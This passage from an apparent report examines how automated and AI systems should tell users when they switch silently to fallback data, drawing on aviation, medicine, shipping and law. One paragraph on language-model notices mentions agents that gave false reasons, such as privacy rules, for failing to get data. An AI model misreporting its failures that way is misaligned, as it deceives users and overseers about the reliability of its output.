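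Students who learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. CRiDiT points in the same direction, but it covers very few cases. Trust rose in 7 of 10 cases when the chatbot added an explanation that left the answer's correctness unchanged, and in both cases when it stated its own limits. Kasneci and Kasneci also cite several studies in which explanations did not consistently lead people to rely on AI to the right degree.

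The emergency manager might therefore take "gauge lost, level estimated from rainfall" to mean that the software has dealt with the problem. She would know why the number could be wrong but not by how much, and at 4.70 metres the size of the error is what makes evacuation the better choice.

The same studies also give a reason for disclosure. Suppose the system switches silently, the estimate is badly wrong, and the manager stops believing the screen. She may then reject accurate readings after engineers replace the gauge. If she knows that the error came from the estimate, she has a reason to distrust estimates and keep using gauge readings. The soldier studies don't show whether people make that distinction, because the students used a single aid whose data did not change.

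### Trauma doctors and a missing blood value

Research on missing medical data comes closer to a real substitution. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (Stempfle, James and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of staff at 29 French trauma centres, most of them doctors in anaesthesia or intensive care. Of the 214 people invited, 55 responded, and 20 of those responses were complete. Respondents were shown a patient with one measurement missing who might be in haemorrhagic shock, a dangerous state caused by blood loss. They were also shown three simple models for predicting shock: a points-based risk score, a linear model and a decision tree.

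When the survey supplied the average haemoglobin value from the dataset, almost all of the 23 people who answered said it did not affect their decision. One said each patient is unique and an average was irrelevant. Another wanted any imputed value to be "clearly indicated, ideally with the associated uncertainty", so that doctors could compare the predictions with and without it.

When a doctor is told that software has replaced a patient's missing value with an average, she can sensibly ignore that average in making her own assessment of the patient. But ignoring it does not help if she then relies on a risk score calculated from it. With the Bern heart-risk data, a doctor who dismissed the averages but accepted the final percentage would have missed the same high-risk women as a doctor who did not know about the averages. To use the notice properly, a doctor needs to see how much the missing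 value could change the result.

When a value is missing, many respondents said they estimate it from the patient's history and condition. Some assume the worst, although one pointed out that this can waste resources. Another suggested replacing a missing prothrombin time, a clotting test, with a different test, thromboelastography. This is also a switch to a fallback source, but the doctor knows about it because she orders the second test herself.

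The decision tree could also replace a missing measurement with a related one that usually leads to the same branch. Fewer respondents knew this method, and it confused some of them, but many said it could be useful if the display clearly marked the substitution. This is the survey's most direct support for a notice, but it is an opinion about a hypothetical display.

When respondents ranked methods, replacing a missing value with an average was among the most popular choices, even though they said that the average haemoglobin value did not help them. The people who answered the survey may differ from those who did not. Stempfle and colleagues did not measure whether doctors make better decisions with a marked value than with an unmarked one, so the survey shows that some doctors want disclosure but not that it helps their patients.

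### Four ways in which a notice can fail

The experiments and the accidents in earlier sections suggest four distinct failures, each with a different remedy:

- *The person does not notice it.* This happened with the "DR" mark on the Royal Majesty. More training in what the letters meant would not have helped, because the officers already knew.
- *She notices it but cannot or does not use it.* The pilots of flight 1951 saw the false height without knowing that the autothrottle depended on it, and by CNN's account, commanders bypassed the age warnings on Iranian targets.
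- *She rejects good output.* The students who distrusted reliable aids after seeing mistakes did this. A notice can cause the same reaction if the fallback is still better than her own judgement.
- *She has seen too many notices and ignores them.* This is *alert fatigue*, and it can defeat a notice that worked well when it was new.

Alert fatigue is a familiar problem in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions, allergies and doses. Researchers usually measure it by the *override rate*, the share of warnings after which the doctor goes ahead anyway. A high rate does not prove fatigue. If 5 of 100 warnings concern a real danger, a doctor who heeds those five and dismisses the rest has an override rate of 95 percent, while a doctor who dismisses all 100 and misses every danger has a rate of 100 percent. Because the rates are so close, researchers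 also have to check whether each override was justified.

The same arithmetic applies to notices about data sources. Suppose one switch in 50 could change the emergency manager's decision and checking each one takes her five minutes. She would spend more than four hours on checks for every notice that mattered. There is also a 67 percent chance ($0.98^{20}$) that her first 20 notices are all harmless. If she then starts to skip them, her reaction is reasonable given her experience, and telling her to be more careful is unlikely to change it. Notifying her only of switches that could change her decision would make the notices rarer and more worth reading.

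The marks on the Royal Majesty's receiver and the age warnings on Iranian targets may both have been too common to stand out. But no one measured in either case how often people had ignored earlier warnings or whether they would have heeded a rarer one.

### From confidence displays to data sources

None of these experiments compared people who knew about a change of data source with people who did not. The icing and meal-planning studies varied information about confidence, the soldier studies varied an explanation, and CRiDiT used general warnings after planted flaws. The French survey involved a replaced value but recorded opinions.

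The results about what people do with information they have taken in probably apply best to fallback notices. A pilot who sees that the aid's confidence has fallen and a flood manager who sees that her gauge is gone both have to choose between following the system and looking for other evidence. The flood manager may even have an advantage, because knowing which gauge is lost helps her decide what to check and whether to call an engineer or walk to the bridge, which she couldn't work out from a confidence of 60 percent.

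The results are much weaker evidence about whether people will notice a switch. In the icing and meal-planning studies, information about confidence was a regular part of the task. A switch to a fallback may come after months without one, while the manager is busy with something else. Based on the 2010 review, we would expect complacency in those conditions. The benefit could therefore be much smaller in daily work than in the simulator.

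The emergency manager may also get less feedback than a pilot. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can often feel the aircraft getting worse and try something else, and McGuirl and Sarter found that the changing display made such reversals more likely. The manager may get no feedback until water comes over the levee. She has to act on the notice alone, so a display that helped pilots correct a first mistake may not help her.

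A confidence display also may not reveal a switch. A model calculates its confidence from the data it receives. If the software passes it a seasonal average as though it were a measurement, the displayed confidence may stay the same, which would mislead a person who has learned to trust the display. The display would need to use the quality flag as an input or come with a separate notice about the source.

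### Notices written by language models

Experiments on notices that language models write about their own fallbacks are hard to find, so any account of how users respond to them is a guess. For example, an agent might report, in the fourth sentence of a long answer, that it could not reach the river gauge and used a typical level for April. The user might overlook this more easily than a coloured label next to the number, or she might find it more useful because she can ask the agent what it means.

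A test would also have to account for false notices. When agents failed to get data, they sometimes blamed privacy rules or a limit on their functions, and a fluent false reason may be more convincing than a blank field. If an agent usually reports its failures, users may also learn to treat the absence of a notice as proof that the data are good. When the agent fails without saying so, they would then be worse off than if they had never expected notices.

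In a convincing experiment, researchers would give people a long run of accurate outputs, switch the source once without warning, and randomly assign them to see no notice, a general warning, a label naming the fallback, or a sentence written by the model. They would score decisions both during the switch and after the primary source came back, to see whether people kept rejecting good data. Each person could face only one switch, since anyone who has seen one will watch for the next. To detect an improvement from 50 to 70 percent correct decisions by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 90 people in each group, or 360 in all. Among the experiments with a reported sample size, the largest, on meal planning, had 18 per group.

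Such a test would still last only an hour or two. Alert fatigue develops over weeks of real work, and the habit of trusting an agent that has always reported its failures may develop that way too. To measure either, a hospital, control room or company would have to record when its systems switched sources, what staff saw and what they did next.

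## What the notice should say and when it should interrupt

Researchers have barely tested notices about data sources, but aircraft designers have been writing them for decades. A modern airliner carries two or three of each important sensor, and its software can switch between them without any action by the pilots. Regulators have therefore had to decide which of these changes pilots need to know about.

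### How a cockpit shows a change of source

FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014), also known as AC 25-11B, is an advisory circular for large aircraft from the United States Federal Aviation Administration. It isn't binding, but it describes an acceptable way to meet the rules that are. It recommends automatic switching of sensor data, especially where several failures could happen together and call for immediate action. It also sets out what the pilots should then see:

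- If pilots or software can choose between several navigation sources, the display should name the selected one.
- The captain and the first officer normally have independent sources for attitude, direction and air data. If a switch leaves both on one sensor, each should get a clear sign that the information could mislead them.
- Pilots should get an alert when the information no longer meets the required integrity level, particularly if it comes from a single sensor.

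A sensor that both pilots share may be as accurate as the one it replaced, but they can no longer catch a fault in it by comparing their displays, because both would show the same wrong value. The circular calls for a notice about that loss even if every number on the screen is still right.

The FAA doesn't ask for a notice every time the source changes. When a change is neither announced nor obvious, it asks only that the crew know the actual status of the systems "when necessary, depending on flight deck philosophy", which leaves much of the decision to the manufacturer.

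Garmin's *AHRS Alerts* (2026), a page from a cockpit display manual, describes alerts that name the fallback source. The display gets attitude and air data, such as airspeed and altitude, from a sensor unit. If the usual unit's data become unavailable, the display can switch automatically to another valid unit and show "ON AHRS2" and "ON ADC2". If every unit is unavailable, it uses the standby instrument and shows "ON AHRS SFD" and "ON ADC SFD".

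These messages name the replacement but not the fault, and they look the same if the pilot made the switch by hand. That may be enough for a trained pilot with a manual. The display also compares redundant sensors. If they disagree by more than a set amount, "MISCOMP" appears in amber and the autopilot disconnects. If there isn't enough data to compare, "NO COMP" appears in white. Other industries could copy the "NO COMP" message. For example, the flood town could show "one gauge only, no cross-check" beside a level that is probably correct.

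### Warnings, cautions and advisories

The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (AC 25.1322-1, 2010) explains how to rank alerts. An alert's level depends on how soon the crew must know and respond, according to definitions that the US Department of Transportation (2013) collected.

| Level | Awareness | Response | Colour | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red | At least two senses, such as a light and a sound |
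| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
| Advisory | Needed, but not immediately | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Usually one sense, where pilots regularly look |

A condition that the crew don't need to know about should not produce an alert. The FAA gives the example of a failed sensor, which may not need an alert if the system has several sensors but does need one if it is the only sensor. Messages for maintenance staff may appear in the cockpit if they don't interfere with the alerts.

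Some alerts may also need to move up a level in certain phases of flight. The flood town could similarly base an alert's level on the height of the river. Losing the gauge might call for an advisory when the river is at 1.2 metres and a warning when it is at 4.70 metres, even though the gauge would need the same repair.

### When an insulin pump loses its glucose readings

The problem is harder for automated insulin systems than for a flood display, because the software itself acts on the data and the user may be asleep. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the body, repeats this calculation every five minutes, according to *SmartAdjust technology*, Innolitics' summary of the device's regulatory filing.

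The pump and the sensor can lose contact, for instance when the body blocks the signal. The system then enters "Automated: Limited" and delivers only *basal* insulin, the steady background dose. After 20 minutes without readings, the app shows "Limited" on its home screen.

The delay of 20 minutes, or about four calculations, keeps short dropouts from producing a notice, but a user's glucose can fall substantially in that time. If it were falling by 0.1 millimoles per litre a minute when the signal stopped, it would go from 5.9 to 3.9, the bottom of the usual target range, before the notice appeared. The word "Limited" correctly describes the pump's reduced function, but the user has to know for herself that a finger-prick test would give her the missing glucose reading.

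The pump can also lose its link to the device that controls it. It then can't receive instructions, so its fallback has to be built in. The older Omnipod DASH returns to its programmed basal rate after an extended loss of communication, according to another filing published by Innolitics. Withholding insulin until the link came back would be dangerous, so the pump needs a dose that is reasonably safe without current data.

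The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the pump and the dosing software in such a system as separate types of device. FDA's *Medical Devices; General Hospital and Personal Use Devices* (2022) puts pumps that accept commands from a separate controller in class II, so they must meet "special controls", requirements written for that type of device. The FDA had put the dosing software in the same class in December 2019.

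### A bad notice and a better one

The FAA's binding rule *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) requires an alert to let the crew identify the problem and work out what to do. The US Department of Transportation's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013) describes a standard three-part format: the system (such as HYD for hydraulics), the location (such as L for left) and the condition (such as FAIL). Pilots can manage with so few words because the message leads them to a checklist.

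A nurse on a night shift is unlikely to have a checklist for a lost data feed, so her notice has to contain more:

- what failed
- since when
- what replaced it, and how old the replacement is
- which outputs are affected
- how much worse they may be
- what to check

Suppose a hospital's software suggests doses of gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. The software uses creatinine, a substance in the blood that builds up when the kidneys work less well, to decide how far apart the doses should be. At 01:40 the link to the laboratory fails, and the software falls back on yesterday's result. A bad notice would be:

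> Data quality warning: one or more sources are degraded. Results may be less accurate. Please use clinical judgement.

All of this is true, but the nurse can't tell which patient or drug it concerns, and she was presumably using her judgement already. A better notice, with invented numbers, would be:

> Bed 12: check creatinine before the 04:00 gentamicin dose. The lab link has been down since 01:40, so this suggestion uses yesterday's creatinine (88, taken at 06:15). Phone the lab on 4410 for the result of the 00:30 sample. If it is above 120, the next dose should wait until 16:00. No other suggestion for this patient uses creatinine.

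The most useful line is probably the one about 120. Software can find this number by running the test for a material substitution in reverse. It raises the creatinine value step by step until the recommendation changes, then prints that value. The nurse or doctor then only has to judge whether a patient whose result was 88 yesterday could be above 120 tonight, and doesn't have to interpret an error range.

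A notice like this might also prevent the false reassurance that explanations can produce, though nobody seems to have tested one. Its length is a drawback, but on a small screen the first line could appear beside the dose, with the rest one tap away.

If an agent produces the suggestion, its one-line failure status could trigger this template, which ordinary software would then fill in.

### Four levels of response

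Showing the nurse this notice every time any feed fails would soon wear her out. Designers can choose between four responses, depending on what the substitution could do to the decision:

| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log the switch | No plausible error would change the decision | The gauge fails with the river at 1.2 metres |
| Put a label beside the value | An error could change the decision, but the decision-maker will look at the value before she acts | A forecast that the manager reads at 06:00 before deciding whether to evacuate |
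| Interrupt with a notice that needs acknowledgement | An error could change the decision, and she may rely on what she saw earlier | The gauge fails at 4.70 metres while she is phoning shelters |
| Withhold the output | Nobody can estimate the error, or software would act on the value in an unsafe way | An agent has only a remembered level for April |

The choice between a label and an interruption depends on whether the decision-maker will look at the value again, because a label works only if she does. If she checked the river at 02:00 and decided to wait until morning, she won't see a label that appears at 02:10 until then. The label also has to be large enough to notice while reading the number. The "DR" mark on the Royal Majesty was too small.

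Withholding a value removes information, so it makes sense only if the decision-maker would do worse with a labelled value than with none. Even then, the screen should show why the value is missing and give her something to check, because otherwise she can't tell a withheld value from a broken screen.

### Sixty notices a day

Many engineers would object that most notices would be noise. Suppose a control room has 20 feeds and each switches to a fallback three times a day, producing 60 notices a day. If 2 percent of the switches matter, about one notice a day is worth reading, and on roughly three days in ten, none are ($0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$).

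The FAA's circular warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts increase the crew's workload, reduce their confidence in the system and may lead them to ignore a real alert. High override rates in hospitals suggest a similar problem. This concern applies to interruptions much more than to logs and labels, so the system should interrupt less often but still record everything.

Suppose software tests each switch and flags 90 percent of those that matter and 5 percent of those that don't. Each day it flags 1.08 of the 1.2 important switches and 2.94 of the 58.8 unimportant ones, so the operator gets about four interruptions, of which about one in four is important. The software misses an important switch about once every eight days. The missed switches still get a label if the designers make that the default for any switch the software can't classify with confidence.

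Whether the misses are acceptable depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the chance that a notice corrects a decision that would otherwise be wrong, $L$ the loss this avoids and $c$ the cost of an interruption. Interrupting is worthwhile if

$$pL > c.$$

If a missed switch does 100 times as much harm as an interruption, notifying the operator of all 60 switches gains $1.2 \times 100 - 60 = 60$ units a day, while notifying her only of the flagged ones gains about 104. If a missed switch does 1,000 times as much harm, the gains are 1,140 and 1,076, so notifying her of every switch is better, provided she reads all 60 notices carefully. If fatigue makes her overlook even 6 percent of them, notifying her only of the flagged switches is better again.

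The filter is the weak point because it relies on an estimate of the fallback's error. If that estimate is too small, the filter suppresses the notices that people need most. Designers should replay past switches to measure how many important ones the filter would have missed, and someone should regularly read a sample of the switches it recorded only in the log.

Grouping related faults also reduces the number of notices. If one broken network cable takes out all 20 feeds, the operator needs only one notice, about the cable. The FAA allows designers to combine several alerts into a higher-level one when they follow from one another. The US Department of Transportation page describes a "collector message" for cases where a combination of faults calls for a different procedure from each fault alone. For example, a flood manager can more safely ignore the loss of one of two rain gauges than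 the loss of both.

### Equivalent backups and Qantas flight 72

A switch to a backup should be reported even when the backup is as accurate as the primary source. If a second gauge replaces the first, the reading may be just as accurate, but no working gauge is left to compare it with, so the next false reading may go undetected. Engineers should hear about the loss, and a "no cross-check" label would show the manager that the reading has no backup.

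Qantas flight 72, in which each substitution lasted about a second, shows a further problem with silent backups. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary of its investigation, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened.

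The A330 has three units that supply its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers push the nose down to prevent it. They normally used the average of the first two units:

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2}.$$

If either value differed too much from the median of the three, the computers held the last valid average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. According to the full ATSB report, the crew got no message about such a rejection.

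On flight 72, the first unit began to send short false spikes of 50.6 degrees, marked as valid. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees. Simulations by Airbus reconstructed what happened next:

1. A spike appeared, and the computers held the old value of 2.3 degrees, which was about right.
2. The spike ended in less than a second, so they did not reject the unit.
3. After 1.2 seconds they went back to live data. For this one sample, they neither limited how fast the value could change nor compared it with the third unit in the usual way.
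4. Another spike was present at that moment. Averaged with the correct value from the second unit, it gave an angle of about 26 degrees.
5. The computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick had no effect.

Holding the old value worked as intended, and the return to the primary source caused the accident. A notice for each hold would have been useless, because nobody can read a message and act on it in 1.2 seconds. Airbus was right to redesign the algorithm.

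A notice about the pattern could have given the crew time to act, because the flight recorder captured the first false angle 113 seconds before the nose dropped. By the time it dropped, the crew had a fault message for the part of the unit that measures attitude and heading, but none for its air data, and they had left the air data switched on. In December 2008, the same kind of fault occurred on another Qantas A330. Its crew followed a procedure written after the accident and switched off the air data 28 seconds after the fault began, and the nose did not drop.

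That comparison suggests 113 seconds could have been enough, but only with a procedure that did not exist in October. But the December flight might have been fine without that procedure. In 2006, a crew left a unit with the same fault running for about 30 minutes without a sudden dive, because the dive required two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Flight 72 had a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first, but the ATSB knew of no other flight with such a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft.

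The flight also supports the objection about noise. The aircraft's own report lists 22 messages that the crew received after the fault began, several of them false. New messages appeared at the top of the list faster than the crew could deal with them, and the crew could not silence the stall and overspeed warnings. They told the ATSB that the constant sounds were a significant distraction. Another message, such as "air data 1 unreliable, switch off", would have helped them only if it had replaced most of the others.

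### Going back to the primary source

A single good reading is weak evidence that a source has recovered, as on flight 72. If an intermittent fault corrupts 30 percent of a gauge's readings at random, one reading will look healthy 70 percent of the time, but ten in a row will look healthy only about 3 percent of the time ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$). Ten readings take ten minutes if the gauge reports every minute and ten hours if it reports every hour. With a slow gauge, comparing the first new readings with the fallback would be quicker.

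After a sensor change, the Omnipod 5 returns from its limited state to full automation once the new sensor has warmed up and glucose values are available, according to Abbott, which makes one of the compatible sensors.

Rapid switching creates a stream of notices even if each switch is correct. If a laboratory link fails for one minute in every ten, a notice for each loss and each return makes 12 an hour. The system may have to switch data sources that often, but it could keep a single notice on display, such as "lab link unreliable since 01:40, last lost at 02:50", and remove it after 30 minutes without another loss. This fits the aviation rule that an alert must disappear when its condition ends, because the condition here is the link's unreliability, not each loss.

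When the primary source returns for good, the label can disappear, unless the new data change a decision someone has already made. If tonight's creatinine turns out to be 141, the nurse needs a second notice: "Bed 12: new result received, gentamicin should now wait until 16:00." If it is 90, she doesn't need one, though anyone who went to the laboratory for the result would like to know that it has arrived.

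### Shift changes and late discoveries

An acknowledgement shows at most that one person has seen the notice. If the night nurse acknowledges it at 01:45 and goes home at 07:00, her replacement may see a dose that looks normal and no notice. The Royal Majesty's receiver was in dead-reckoning mode for more than 33 hours, and every officer who came on watch took over the same wrong position.

The FAA's guidance covers a related problem within one crew. If pilots can clear a message while its condition persists, they should be able to recall it and to tell that stored messages exist. A hospital or control room could sensibly extend this by showing each incoming person the substitutions that are still open and could affect a decision, and requiring a new acknowledgement. The list should include what the previous shift did about them, such as "lab phoned at 02:00, result expected at 08:00".

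Sometimes people discover a silent substitution only after it has ended. Suppose engineers find that the laboratory link repeated old creatinine results for nine days, during which the software made 1,400 dose suggestions. The engineers should recalculate each suggestion with the correct data, because an email to all staff about "possible inaccuracies" would leave every doctor to work out which patients were affected. If 35 patients would have had a different suggestion and 12 of them are still in hospital, somebody should phone their doctors that day. Somebody should also check whether the other 23 were harmed, and tell any who were.

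The corrections should appear beside the original suggestions instead of overwriting them. Anyone who later asks why a doctor gave a certain dose needs to see what was on her screen at the time.

All of this requires the system to record which source it used and when. Insulin users have a simple version of this record. Glooko's *How do I view the system details data from my Omnipod 5* explains that the company's reports show which modes delivered the insulin over a chosen period. A sample report in LMC's *OP5 Patient Glooko Brochure* (2025) covers about a week and includes the line "Automated: Limited 1% (1h)". A doctor can see from this that the fallback was rare, but she would also need to know which hour it was to tell whether it explains a low reading at three in the morning.

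A record should also identify the physical device, because otherwise engineers won't see that the same one keeps failing briefly and then passing its tests. The unit that failed on flight 72 had produced the same kind of fault on the same aircraft in September 2006, but it passed its tests afterwards and stayed in service. That one earlier fault might not have justified replacing it. According to the ATSB, the airline's history for each unit did not include faults that had not led to its removal, which was consistent with normal practice in the industry.

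### Hiding a failure from adversaries

One good argument for keeping a substitution quiet is that announcing it can help attackers. If a bank's fraud-detection model loses its main data feed and falls back on a few simple rules, a banner on the bank's website would let thieves know that fraud is easier to get away with. Announcing that a warehouse camera is broken or that a network sensor has stopped detecting intruders carries the same risk.

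The risk of alerting attackers is a reason to limit who gets the notice. A bank's fraud team, for example, can learn of the switch on an internal screen and check large transfers by hand, while customers see nothing until the feed is back. If the fraud team didn't know either, nobody would compensate for the weaker rules. An attacker who caused the failure, for instance by jamming a satellite signal, already knows about it, so secrecy would only keep it from the people under attack.

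Disclosure can conflict with security when the decision-makers are the public. A customer deciding whether to trust a payment request might want to know that her bank's checks are temporarily weaker, but the bank can't tell her without also telling thieves. It could protect her without a notice by delaying large payments until the data feed returns, and publish what happened afterwards. For a flood warning, a weather forecast or a drug dose, it is hard to think of an adversary who would gain much from the notice, so a company that cites security as its reason for hiding such a switch should have to explain who the adversary is.

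## What laws and standards require

No law seems to require every AI system to announce a switch to a fallback source. Existing rules apply to particular fields, and they differ in who has to tell whom, about what and when, and in whether they cover the fallback explicitly or only by implication. The most explicit rules are in shipping, where investigators asked for them after the Royal Majesty ran aground.

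### Navigation systems on ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, sets performance standards for ships' equipment. Its *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007) covers systems that combine at least route monitoring and collision avoidance on shared displays. It recommends that governments hold systems installed since 1 January 2011 to this standard, and those installed between 2000 and 2010 to an earlier one. Manufacturers can't treat the standard as optional, even though its text says "should" throughout, because SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires type-approved navigation systems to conform to the appropriate performance standards.

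If an antenna cable came loose, as the Royal Majesty's did, on a ship that meets this standard, the receiver would mark its positions as invalid. The navigation system, unlike the Royal Majesty's, would read the mark, because it should not use data that fail a validity check unless another standard specifically allows it. The system should also compare data from at least two independent sources if it has them, and the Royal Majesty had a second source in its working Loran-C receiver. If the system can't verify a position, it should not use that position to steer the ship.

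If data that the system is using become invalid or unavailable, it alerts the officers with a *warning*, the middle of three alert levels, which starts with a short sound and a flashing message. If nobody acknowledges the warning within 60 seconds (the default), it becomes an alarm, which keeps sounding until somebody acknowledges it. If a position sensor fails while the ship is automatically following a programmed track, as the Royal Majesty was, the system gives an alarm immediately.

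When a sensor fails, a ship's navigation system should show the crew which alternatives are available. While a fallback for navigational information is in use, IMO asks for "a permanent indication of the failed input information and the fall-back activated", so an officer who comes on watch twelve hours later can still see that the position is an estimate. Each value should appear with its source, such as a sensor, a calculation or manual input. If the system is degraded, the crew should be able to understand the nature of the failure and its consequences.

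This covers much of what a good notice needs, but the standard doesn't require the system to show how large the error may be. After a day of dead reckoning, the captain would have needed that figure to decide how far to stay from the shoals.

Under the standard, data should also keep their quality flag, source and check results as they pass through the software, so that each later function can determine whether they are good enough for its purpose. This goes further than the power-grid guidance.

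Two further rules concern the switch. A change of sensor should not cause sudden changes in steering commands, and after a fallback, the system should return to normal operation only when the operator confirms it. Waiting for confirmation suits a ship, which has minutes to spare, but would not have suited the computers on Qantas flight 72, which held an old value for 1.2 seconds at a time.

The standard is less clear about dead reckoning. One paragraph says that data should not be used to control the ship automatically if the system cannot check their integrity. Another says that if the sensors can't supply the data for automatic control, dead reckoning should provide them "as far as practicable". Without the satellite signal or another independent source, a dead-reckoned position is hard to check. The two paragraphs are compatible if dead reckoning is used only briefly while the alarm is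 sounding, but the standard sets no time limit.

Manufacturers must also supply training material that explains the fallback sequence for every navigation parameter. A qualified user should normally be able to finish the material for a typical system within 30 minutes. Such training could have taught the Royal Majesty's officers that their autopilot would keep steering by dead-reckoned positions.

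The IMO has since updated these rules in *Amendments to Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS) (Resolution MSC.252(83))*, which apply to systems installed from 1 July 2020. IEC (2021) sets out how to test compliance and notes that a separate IMO standard on bridge alerts, MSC.302(87), now takes precedence on alert management. The 60-second limit comes from the 2007 text, so a manufacturer would have to check it against the newer standard.

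### Advice to doctors in the United States

American law excludes medical software from regulation as a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as laboratory results in a patient's record. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgement. And it must let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

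FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one the agency had issued three weeks earlier, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document.

Under the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the output show the clinician relevant information about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". According to the law firm Covington, the 2026 guidance keeps the 2022 recommendations on what to tell clinicians and puts more emphasis on usability. Developers should put the information that matters most to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader.

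The guidance gives two examples that involve missing data. In one, software lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the medical record. In the other, software uses the daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. It shows the date of the measurement and identifies limitations such as the number of days with no step data.

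In both examples, the clinician learns about the gap along with the recommendation, when she needs to know. But neither example mentions a replacement value. Suppose a heart-risk calculator has no blood pressure reading for a patient and uses the average for all patients instead. The message "blood pressure missing" would match the kidney example, but the doctor might assume the calculator had left blood pressure out. The FDA also wants developers to identify the inputs behind a recommendation, which is a good argument for showing the average too. The guidance therefore implies that software should disclose a fallback value, but does not state this directly.

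This advice creates no duty to disclose, because the FDA's guidance documents generally describe its current thinking and don't bind anyone. Developers may satisfy the fourth condition in another way. But a company whose software hides missing inputs risks losing the exclusion, in which case the FDA would treat the software as a medical device.

The advice also doesn't cover the most urgent decisions. The FDA doesn't think software for time-critical decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, so such software remains a device. The program that suggests a gentamicin dose for 04:00 would probably be a device, as would any software that advises patients instead of professionals. Devices have their own requirements, such as the special controls for insulin pumps, but this guidance's advice about missing and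 corrupted inputs is for software that isn't regulated as a device. A silent fallback is likely to do more harm in an urgent decision than in a routine one, so the FDA should give device makers the same advice.

The FDA has also not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley gives a recommendation to respond within 24 hours as an example of one that would make software a device.

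The FDA justifies excluding urgent decisions partly by citing automation bias, which it says increases when people have no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency supports this claim with a single paper from 2004. That is thin support for such an important rule. The 2010 research review makes the general concern about automation bias reasonable, but it emphasized attention more than urgency, so the FDA's claim about time pressure could use better evidence.

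### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity. They also include AI in some products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. It is not clear that a flood-warning model counts as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that dispatch emergency services but doesn't mention forecasts of natural hazards.

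The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a hospital buys dosing software, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Four articles are relevant to fallback sources.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. A switch from a laboratory's live results to yesterday's values could easily qualify, but the article doesn't list it. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the logs must show which reference database the system checked. A nurse won't read a log before she gives a dose, so logging alone doesn't tell her that the system has switched.

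**Article 13** requires providers to supply instructions for use that state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If a provider knows that its fallback doubles the typical error, the instructions should include that. The hospital would receive this information when it buys the system, possibly years before the laboratory link fails. The article also requires the system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This requirement could support an on-screen notice, but it doesn't mention one.

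Article 14, on human oversight, is the best argument for a notice at the moment of a switch. The people who oversee a system must be able to monitor its operation, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. A nurse can't do this if the system displays yesterday's creatinine result exactly as it would display today's. A provider could reply that these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate" and that its training course already explains the fallback.

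Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The Act doesn't require a backup plan, nor does it require the system to tell anyone when a backup takes over. A provider could therefore make its system more resilient by adding a good fallback that takes over without anyone being told.

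Together, the articles require a record of relevant events, advance information about limits, and a design that people can oversee. None explicitly requires a notice when the system switches sources. A court or regulator could still find that a system without such a notice violates Article 14, especially if the switch could change a decision about someone's health. This would be easier to argue for a material substitution than for a harmless one, and the rule should distinguish between the two.

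These requirements do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Until then, much depends on technical standards. If a company follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has formally recognized, authorities presume that its system meets the matching parts of the law. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on subjects including logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The two bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the lack of finished standards was one reason for postponing the requirements. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covers how companies manage quality, not what a system shows its users.

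A requirement for a visible notice would fit naturally in the standards on transparency and oversight. It could use the IMO's sentence about the failed input and the activated fallback almost unchanged. It would mainly need to add a test of whether the switch could affect a decision, because a ship has a handful of position sources and an AI system may have hundreds of inputs.

Ordinary chatbots are mostly outside the high-risk rules. The Act requires their providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require a chatbot to tell the user that it answered from memory without searching the web.

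### Machine learning in aviation

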